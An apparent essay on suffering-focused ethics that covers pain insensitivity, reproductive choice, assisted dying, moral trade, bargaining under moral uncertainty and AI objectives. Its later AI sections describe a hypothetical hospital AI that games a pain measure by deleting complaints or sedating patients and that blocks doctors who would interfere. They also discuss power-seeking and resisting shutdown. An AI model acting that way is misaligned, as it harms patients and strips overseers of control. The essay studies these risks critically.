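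Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Abdella Habib and colleagues described in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019, is the best-known example of someone living well with very little pain. Doctors noticed her in her mid-sixties, when she needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that patients usually find very painful. One of her hips had earlier degenerated severely without hurting her. She often burned herself while cooking and realised only when she smelled her skin burning. She scored zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

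Habib and colleagues found that Cameron had a common variant of the *FAAH* gene and was missing a stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which they named *FAAH-OUT*. *FAAH* produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and the variant makes this enzyme less active. She had unusually high levels of anandamide in her blood. In 2023, Hajar Mikaeili and colleagues showed in *Brain* that *FAAH-OUT* normally helps keep *FAAH* switched on, so losing part of it reduces the enzyme's activity further.

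Cameron's case shows that someone with low pain and low anxiety can bring up a family and reach old age, but it shows little about how often that would happen. She came to scientists' attention because her good health was puzzling, whereas a person with the same genes who died of an unnoticed injury at 20 would probably never have been studied. Cameron also reports being forgetful, which may or may not be connected. Mikaeili and colleagues found changes in the activity of more than a thousand other genes in her cells, so copying her mutation would alter much more than pain.

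Drugs have not reproduced her condition. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, a drug that blocked the FAAH enzyme killed one volunteer and put five others in hospital, probably because it also affected other enzymes. A different FAAH blocker was safe but did not relieve arthritis pain.

More complete insensitivity to pain is dangerous. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues traced it to mutations in the gene *SCN9A* in three families from northern Pakistan. The affected children had injured their lips and tongues by biting them, and most had broken bones. One boy had become known for street performances in which he put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died before he turned 14, after jumping off a roof.

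Pearce can reply that he wants to reduce pain without removing all warning signals, but a warning may need to hurt to be effective. The surgeon Paul Brand, who treated people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy, built devices that used lights and buzzers to warn them of dangerous pressure. Patients ignored these signals. Electric shocks worked better, but patients switched them off whenever they wanted to finish something. This is evidence against replacing pain with a device, but it is weaker evidence against Pearce's idea, in which the signal would be a drop in the person's mood and so harder to ignore. Nobody has tested whether such a drop would make a young child let go of a hot pan.

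### Choosing for a child

With so little evidence, parents should not choose Cameron's mutation for a child now. It is harder to say what they could choose if the mutation were safe. Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off choices that the child ought to be able to make as an adult. This counts against permanently removing a capacity, because an adult born without an ordinary sense of pain may have no way to acquire it, while an adult who has it can take a painkiller. But waiting until the child is grown would not undo the years she had spent in agony. A treatment that reduced severe pain and could later be reversed would satisfy both concerns.

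The method of preventing pain matters too. If parents alter an embryo, the child may later complain that they changed her. If they choose one embryo over another because it will feel less pain, the child they get would not otherwise have existed. Their choice may still be bad, but it is hard to say that it made her worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

Refusing a safe treatment for a child would also be a choice, and its seriousness would depend on how much the child would suffer without it. Other mutations in *SCN9A*, the gene that is inactive in the Pakistani children, make it too active and cause inherited erythromelalgia, a disorder that brings attacks of burning pain in the feet and hands. Parents who refused to correct such a mutation because they believed pain builds character would resemble the believer who makes his young son fast. A court could reasonably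 overrule them, as courts overrule parents who refuse blood transfusions. But it would have much less reason to make parents remove a child's capacity for ordinary sadness or nervousness. Those feelings are milder and can be useful, and people disagree widely about whether a life without them would be better. A government with the power to decide which temperaments are acceptable could also misuse that power.

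Even without a law, parents might not feel free to refuse. If most children were protected against severe pain, people could ask the parents of an unprotected child to explain themselves, as they might ask Velleman's patient.

Severe depression and chronic pain make lives more alike by keeping people in bed and away from the work and friends that would distinguish them. Ending agony and despair would reduce variety in one sense, because there would be fewer kinds of experience, but that is a weak reason to keep them. Someone who gains ten active years from treatment will probably add more variety to her life than the illness did.

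The worry is more serious for values and ways of life. The hermit's vow to meet pain with a clear mind would make no sense to people who could not feel much pain, and traditions of fasting and endurance might die out. Many people would not want to be cheerful at a child's funeral, because they think grief is part of loving someone. Pearce could let adults keep or restore these capacities if they wished, but adults who had never felt grief could hardly judge what they were missing.

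### Where consent runs out

When an informed adult decides about her own life, and any harm would fall mainly on her, her consent can settle what other people may do, even if they disagree about the worth of life or how bad pain is. Taylor could ask for help to die, another patient with the same disease could refuse it, and a doctor could respect both decisions.

This becomes less clear when illness changes the person. Bill C-41 would let people with an incurable illness such as dementia ask in advance for an assisted death, to take place once they can no longer consent. The argument for this resembles the one about early deaths in *Carter*, because people who expect to lose their capacity may otherwise end their lives too soon. According to Borden Ladner Gervais' *Bill C-41* (2026), a law firm's summary, the request would have to describe the observable signs of illness that the person expects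 to cause intolerable suffering. Provinces could decide whether to allow such requests. Quebec already does, and Alberta has said it will not.

Suppose a woman writes that she wants to die when she no longer recognises her children, but when that time comes, she spends her days happily painting. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin argued that respect for her autonomy favours her earlier, considered wishes. The Canadian justice minister, however, says in the Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* that patients who remain content would not qualify for assisted dying, even if they meet the conditions they once set out. Giving priority to relieving suffering leads to the same result, because killing her would not relieve any.

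People who can still speak for themselves also change their minds. The politician Todd Doherty told the House of Commons that his mother, who had leukaemia, had set a date for her assisted death and refused when the day came. He was frustrated because he knew what pain lay ahead, but he accepted that the choice was hers. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to refuse as clearly, so the only sign of refusal might be a struggle or a frightened look.

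One person's consent cannot settle a conflict over what happens to another. A parent may accept the risks of life for a child, but the child cannot consent before she exists. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin illustrated the difficulty in 1999 with a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island whose people he cannot contact. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad to have the gold and still feel that the man had no right to take the risk, because nobody needed rescuing. Parents similarly expose a child to serious harm for the sake of benefits she did not need before she existed. The comparison is imperfect because the islanders could have gone on living without the gold, but the child would not have existed if her parents had decided against having her.

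Most people are glad to be alive, which gives parents some reassurance about having children. A child's later approval gives much less reassurance to parents who would choose the child's temperament. A girl whose genes make her calm and cheerful will probably approve of having them, but she would probably approve of almost anything else her parents had done too.

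## One objective or several: compromise, moral uncertainty and AI

People who disagree about what should happen to somebody else can't settle the matter by their own consent, but they can still look for an arrangement that each prefers to fighting. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes trades that are possible only because the traders have different moral views.

### Trading between moral views

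In Ord's first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and achieves much more of what they care about, and neither has to change the other's mind.

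Even people on opposite sides of an issue can make a deal that both prefer. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Similarly, someone who wants to ban a dangerous sport to prevent suffering and someone who opposes the ban to protect liberty could both give their campaign money to a hospice instead.

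The trade can work even if Rebecca and Christopher each believe their own side spends money twice as well as the other side does. Each then thinks the two gifts together do as much good as $500 for his or her own campaign. They should trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for the campaign.

A website called Repledge tried to organise such trades before the 2012 American presidential election. It planned to match donations to the two main parties, send the matched money to charity and pass on only the surplus. It closed before making any trades, probably because of legal doubts about political donations.

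Trust is a more general obstacle. Paul can check Victoria's receipts, but they can't show that she wouldn't have given the money anyway. People might also take up a harmful habit hoping to be paid to stop. Ord points out that people with strict rules against lying and breaking promises make good trading partners, whereas most consequentialists would think it right to break a deal if nobody could find out and breaking it did more good. A doctor who would secretly drug the hermit's tea may therefore find it hard to make agreements with people who value freedom.

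### Acting on several theories at once

One person can also be torn between moral views. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine that Jane is giving away her savings and finds total utilitarianism and anti-natalism equally plausible. A total utilitarian would fund a fertility programme that leads to two extra births. An anti-natalist, who thinks it wrong to have children, would fund contraception that prevents two. If Jane splits her money equally, the two gifts cancel out. Both views favour malaria nets over achieving nothing, so two people with these views would agree to spend everything on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should do the same.

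Philosophers have proposed several general methods for choosing under moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare them using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She also sees a 30 per cent chance that pigs matter too but clams don't, which favours linguine with clams, and a 10 per cent chance that all animals matter, which favours lentil curry. She puts the remaining 20 per cent on the view that the only relevant rule is never to eat pork.

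| Method | What Kira should do | Her dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Follow the theory she finds most probable | Pork pie |
| Favourite option | Choose the dish most likely to be permissible | Linguine with clams |
| Maximum expected value | Choose the dish with the best average score across theories | Probably lentil curry |
| Moral parliament | Choose what delegates for the theories would agree on | Probably lentil curry |

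Someone who follows her favourite theory or option ignores how much is at stake. Maximising expected value takes the stakes into account, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends it at book length. For each dish, Kira multiplies the probability of each theory by the value that theory gives the dish, then adds up the results. Suppose pie, linguine and curry are worth 3, 2 and 1 as meals, but a dish scores −50 on any theory that condemns it, and the rule against pork gives the linguine and curry 0. The pie then scores −28.8, the linguine −3.6 and the curry 0.8.

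The −50 is hard to justify because Kira needs a common scale for theories that may share no unit, which is the problem of incommensurability again. She also risks what philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory she barely believes determines her decisions because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. If she represented lexical priority for preventing extreme suffering as infinite value, a 1 per cent chance that the view was true would be enough to decide every case in which extreme suffering was at stake. She could instead follow Knutsson and refuse to represent that priority as a number, but then she could not calculate an average.

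The moral parliament is an attempt to avoid this. Bostrom (2009) first sketched it as a metaphor that he did not think was exactly correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, so Kira's parliament of 100 has 40 members who care only about human welfare. The delegates bargain before they vote. Newberry and Ord suggest that they should bargain as if a lottery would decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. Even ten delegates then have bargaining power, because the other 90 want to remove the 10 per cent chance of an outcome they hate. No lottery is held after the vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

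A theory's delegates can't gain more votes by claiming that the stakes are enormous. But the method can produce cycles. If a third of the delegates prefer *A* to *B* to *C*, a third prefer *B* to *C* to *A*, and a third prefer *C* to *A* to *B*, then *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, each by two to one. The delegates could avoid this by holding a single vote on all the decisions in Kira's life, but no real person could work out what they would choose.

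### A bargain between two groups

Suppose one group that prioritizes reducing suffering and another that prioritizes freedom must agree on a health policy. Under policy X, the government pays for pain relief and lets doctors treat people who refuse treatment. Under policy Y, it protects everyone's right to refuse treatment and pays for very little. Under policy Z, it pays for pain relief and protects most refusals. Each group scores the policies by its own values, and both give a score of 0 to failing to agree.

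One way to choose is to multiply the two groups' gains over having no agreement and pick the option with the largest product. Economists call this the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. Another is to pick the option with the largest weighted sum of scores, with weight *w* on the suffering-first group's score and 1 − *w* on the other group's.

| Policy | Suffering-first | Freedom-first | Nash product | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Sum, *w* = 0.8 |
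|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash product selects Z. The weighted sum also selects Z when the groups have equal weight. But if the group that favors X has weight *w*, X scores 10*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w*, which is more than Z's 7 once *w* is above two thirds.

An advantage of multiplying the scores is that the groups don't need a common unit. If the suffering-first group tripled all its scores, every product would triple and Z would still win. With a weighted sum at *w* = 0.5, the same tripling would give X 15.5 and Z 14, so a group could get its way by exaggerating its scores.

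Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this method to theories instead of groups. They raise each gain to the power of the theory's probability before multiplying, so more probable theories have more influence. They also allow lotteries between options. If the suffering-first view has a probability of 0.8 in the example, a weighted sum would choose X, but the bargaining method chooses a lottery with a 47 per cent chance of X and a 53 per cent chance of Z, which gives the two sides expected scores of 8.4 and 4.2.

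Lotteries can also make compromise harder. If Z gave each group only 5, its product of 25 would still be higher than that of X or Y. But a coin toss between X and Y would give each group an expected 5.5, for a product of 30.25. Many people would prefer this version of Z to a coin toss that leaves one side with almost nothing. No weighted sum could rank it first, because X or Y would always score at least 5.5.

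In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that at least one way of maximising expected value was better than bargaining. In the 2024 published version, they treated this as an open question.

### What bargaining leaves out

The Nash product depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose the suffering-first group already controls the health ministry, and so gets 8 while the other group gets 0 if the talks fail. It will then reject Z, which gives it only 7, leaving X as the only possible agreement. The method doesn't take into account whether the group deserves its control of the ministry.

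Threats have a similar effect. If the suffering-first group can threaten to close the other group's schools, failure to agree might be worth 0 to the first group and −20 to the second. The second group then gains 21 from X and 27 from Z, so the product is 10 × 21 = 210 for X and 7 × 27 = 189 for Z. The suffering-first group gets X, its favourite policy, without carrying out the threat. A fair procedure therefore needs rules about which threats don't count, and the groups can't derive those rules from the bargaining method.

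Bargaining between moral theories that one person is unsure about raises a different problem, because there is no actual negotiation to show what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several ways to define that outcome, such as doing nothing or choosing a theory at random. None is obviously correct, though the choice can change the result.

The worst problem is that some of the beings who suffer most have no seat in the negotiation. Ord accepts that a trade can harm outsiders, but thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part. That may be true of outsiders whom many people care about. But a young cod or a person born in 200 years can offer nothing in exchange, so their interests count only if a participant gives up something for them. Human trustees could represent them, but someone would have to decide how many seats they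 get. If every fish had a seat, fish would outweigh all human interests, while a single seat for all fish might make almost no difference.

### Minimising suffering by machine

An official told to minimise suffering will probably understand that this doesn't include sedating the whole town. But engineers who build AI systems often have to express an aim as a number. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the engineers then train the system to produce answers that this program scores highly.

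Suppose a hospital's AI system ranks plans by how much pain patients report.

| Plan | Reported pain | Actual pain | Patients' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present care | 100 | 100 | High |
| Better pain relief | 40 | 45 | High |
| Heavy sedation for everyone | 5 | 10 | None |
| Delete patients' complaints | 0 | 100 | High |

If the system can find only the first two plans, it will choose better pain relief, which everyone will welcome. A more capable system that finds all four will delete the complaints. If the engineers then improve the measure so that it tracks actual pain, the system will choose sedation, because its objective still omits patients' control. A system that could carry out any plan would find that it could eliminate pain by leaving no patients alive, which is Smart's objection in a new form.

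Doctors and patients would presumably try to stop such a plan. If the system could predict this, plans that kept them from interfering would score even better. According to Eckersley, the main reason to fear very specific objectives is that other agents will often work against them, so a powerful system may have reason to take away those agents' power.

The danger from an AI system depends on how many plans it can consider, how much it can do without permission, and how much its objective leaves out, so none of this shows that a program that only advises a nurse is dangerous. But even a perfect measure of suffering would not remove the danger for anyone who values something besides the absence of suffering.

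### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley proposed giving AI systems uncertain objectives. He started from the impossibility theorems of population ethics, in which several plausible conditions produce a cycle. He had no confidence that people could agree on which condition to give up, and thought it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system that makes important decisions about people's lives.

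One version lets the system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as a pluralist would. Suppose one condition requires ranking *A* above *B*, a second requires *B* above *C*, and a third requires *C* above *A*. Dropping only the third ranking doesn't leave *A* and *C* unranked, because the first two imply that *A* is above *C*. At least two of the three comparisons must therefore be uncertain.

The other version gives each ranking a probability. Any complete ranking must break at least one link in a cycle, so the probabilities of breaking the links must add up to at least 1. With *n* links, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. In a cycle of three, the system must therefore give at least one condition a chance of a third or more of being violated, however the engineers spread the uncertainty.

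A system that can't rank two options could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random or search for a better option, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. He suggests a rule under which the system acts only if one option is sufficiently more likely to be best than the next, and otherwise asks for supervision. The rule matters because a system that maximised the average of its possible objectives would again have a single objective.

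He also conjectured that powerful systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture is doubtful. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a system might seek them while still uncertain about its own. People who could switch it off would also threaten nearly any objective it might have. Uncertainty protects people better if it makes the system ask them what to do, and if they can refuse.

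### Pluralistic alignment

By 2024, researchers were trying to make language models reflect many values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this. Suppose the hermit asks a model whether she should take a painkiller.

- An **Overton** model sets out the range of reasonable answers, including the case for keeping her vow and the case for relieving her pain. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people in a society regard as acceptable.
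- A **steerable** model answers from a perspective the user chooses, such as that of her religious tradition.
- A **distributional** model gives answers in the same proportions as some population. If 70 per cent of people would tell her to take the drug, so would the model, 70 per cent of the time.

Each approach has a weakness. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, a user may steer a model towards cruelty, and a model that matches a prejudiced population will give prejudiced answers in the same proportion. These approaches also suit advice better than action, because a model can describe both sides of the hermit's choice, but a robot doctor has to either put the drug in her tea or leave it out.

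Researchers in multi-objective learning approach such choices by keeping a separate score for each aim. They discard an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the bargaining example, this rules out having no agreement but leaves X, Y and Z. Some methods from this period let a user adjust the balance between aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, after training, but the user still has to decide what the balance should be.

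Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this only postpones the problem. When the system acts, it must still pick one of the remaining options, and he sees three ways to do so. It can use a weighting, perhaps a hidden one, which treats incommensurable values as commensurable. It can choose arbitrarily, which he thinks means giving up the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a person each time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions. Written principles have the same problem, because an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle what to do when the two conflict.

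Spizzirri is right that separate scores don't determine a choice, but an arbitrary choice isn't always a failure. The councillors who could reasonably fund either the clinic or the language school do nothing wrong by picking one, and an AI system would do nothing wrong either if they had authorised it to choose between the two. The system could consult them only when the stakes are high and the options are hard to compare, much as a junior doctor consults a senior one.

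More broadly, he claims that any fixed statement of values will become inadequate as AI changes the world. He uses the example of consent. A system may get a user's explicit approval only because it has spent months building the user's trust, a possibility its designers may not have considered. He therefore favours systems whose values keep developing through contact with people, though he accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible. One risk is that a system that can revise all its values might revise its opposition to torture. People who believe in side constraints will want at least a few values to stay fixed.

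### Flourishing and consistency

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should aim higher than preventing harm. They compare current safety work to negative utilitarianism because both concentrate on what is bad, and they point out that an AI system could avoid every listed harm without helping anyone to live well. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the proposal is not the policy of those companies.

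Popper's warning about governments that promote happiness also applies to AI companies. A company whose system talks to hundreds of millions of people could spread one idea of a good life more effectively than most governments. Laukkonen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reject treating well-being as a single objective and want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them, with many centres of oversight instead of one. A user has authorised a system's reminders to drink less if she asked for that help, but not if the system secretly decided that she should drink less.

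This answer works well when a user's goals mainly affect her own life. It helps less when she wants advice on disciplining a child harshly, or when she asks for a system that flatters her and this immediate wish conflicts with her higher aims. In the second case, the system's designers must decide which wish reflects what she really wants, and Berlin distrusted people who claimed to know that.

A different criticism is that today's models may be too inconsistent to follow any set of values, plural or not. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models three simulated jobs, each leading to a choice between two defensible actions. A model monitoring a factory had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. In the second job, it had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to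 a confused elderly customer, and in the third, how much to tell a customer about a company's use of personal data.

Libert and colleagues wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also added versions in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same action. They tested whether a model's choices stayed the same when only the wording changed, moved in one direction as the harm grew, and were far from random. They also tested whether the model avoided options that everybody opposed. No model did well in all three jobs. Rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points.

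These were short scripted situations that forced an immediate choice, so the results may not predict how models behave in real workplaces. A pluralist could also object to counting coin-toss behaviour as a fault, since choosing at random between incommensurable options may be reasonable. But treating two equally vulnerable customers differently because someone phrased their situations differently is hard to defend, because a model that does this is responding to the wording rather than balancing freedom against suffering. The results also suggest that present models are not consistent single-minded maximisers, so the hospital example is a warning about more capable systems rather than a description of current ones.

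In the same paper, Libert and colleagues say they have argued elsewhere that no single system can be fairly aligned with many people at once. Sen's theorem is part of the background, but the conflict it describes arises only for some sets of preferences. A system that served people well in most cases and left the rest to courts or elections could still be worth having.

### What developers have written

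Some AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to weigh many values, including people's welfare and autonomy. Where ethical traditions disagree, it favours cooperation, compromise and terms that people with deep differences could accept. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain extreme power illegitimately. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly rule out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or civic participation.

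Anthropic's document combines judgement with a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The prohibitions are side constraints, not goals, so they don't give a system a reason to seize control to stop others from seizing it.

The documents show what the companies intend, and the inconsistency that Libert and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that their models behave that way. Each company also writes its own document and can revise it, so even a document that opposes concentrated power leaves a great deal of power with the company.

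### A floor against extreme suffering

Someone who puts suffering first may find this emphasis on compromise complacent. Ord's traders accept only deals that each of them prefers to the present situation, which includes a great deal of agony. People who benefit from a cruel practice can keep it going by refusing every offer. In a slaveholding society, an Overton model might have presented support for slavery as one reasonable view, and a distributional model would have given answers defending slavery as often as the public did. Uncertainty can also become an excuse for delay, which harms people in pain much more than the officials who are uncertain.

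Pluralists can answer that compromise should take place above a floor. The two groups might first rule out any policy that leaves people in extreme suffering they don't accept when the government could relieve it without doing comparable harm. They could then bargain over the remaining policies. Popper, Berlin and Shklar disagreed on much, but each gave special importance to preventing terrible suffering or cruelty. Laukkonen and colleagues note that pain is more universal than any idea of living well, and that avoiding harm is easier to justify to people with different values.

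People could probably agree on such a floor more easily than on a complete ranking of values, but they would still argue about what it covers. Most people think agony is terrible, yet they disagree about whether fish can feel it, whether a patient may choose death to escape it, and who should pay to relieve it. A floor can also require large sacrifices of other values. If Z left a few people in agony that X would relieve, ruling out Z would cut the freedom-first group's score from 7 to 1.

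It is especially important to specify what kind of rule the floor is when it applies to an AI system. A system can always obey the rule "never cause extreme suffering" by refusing to act. But if the rule is "ensure that nobody suffers extremely" and it takes priority over everything else, the system again has a single objective, and a reason to control anyone who might get in the way. The first rule is much safer, but it doesn't require the system to help a patient with untreated cancer pain. People would have to give the system the further task of helping her, with limits on what it may do and a way for her to refuse.
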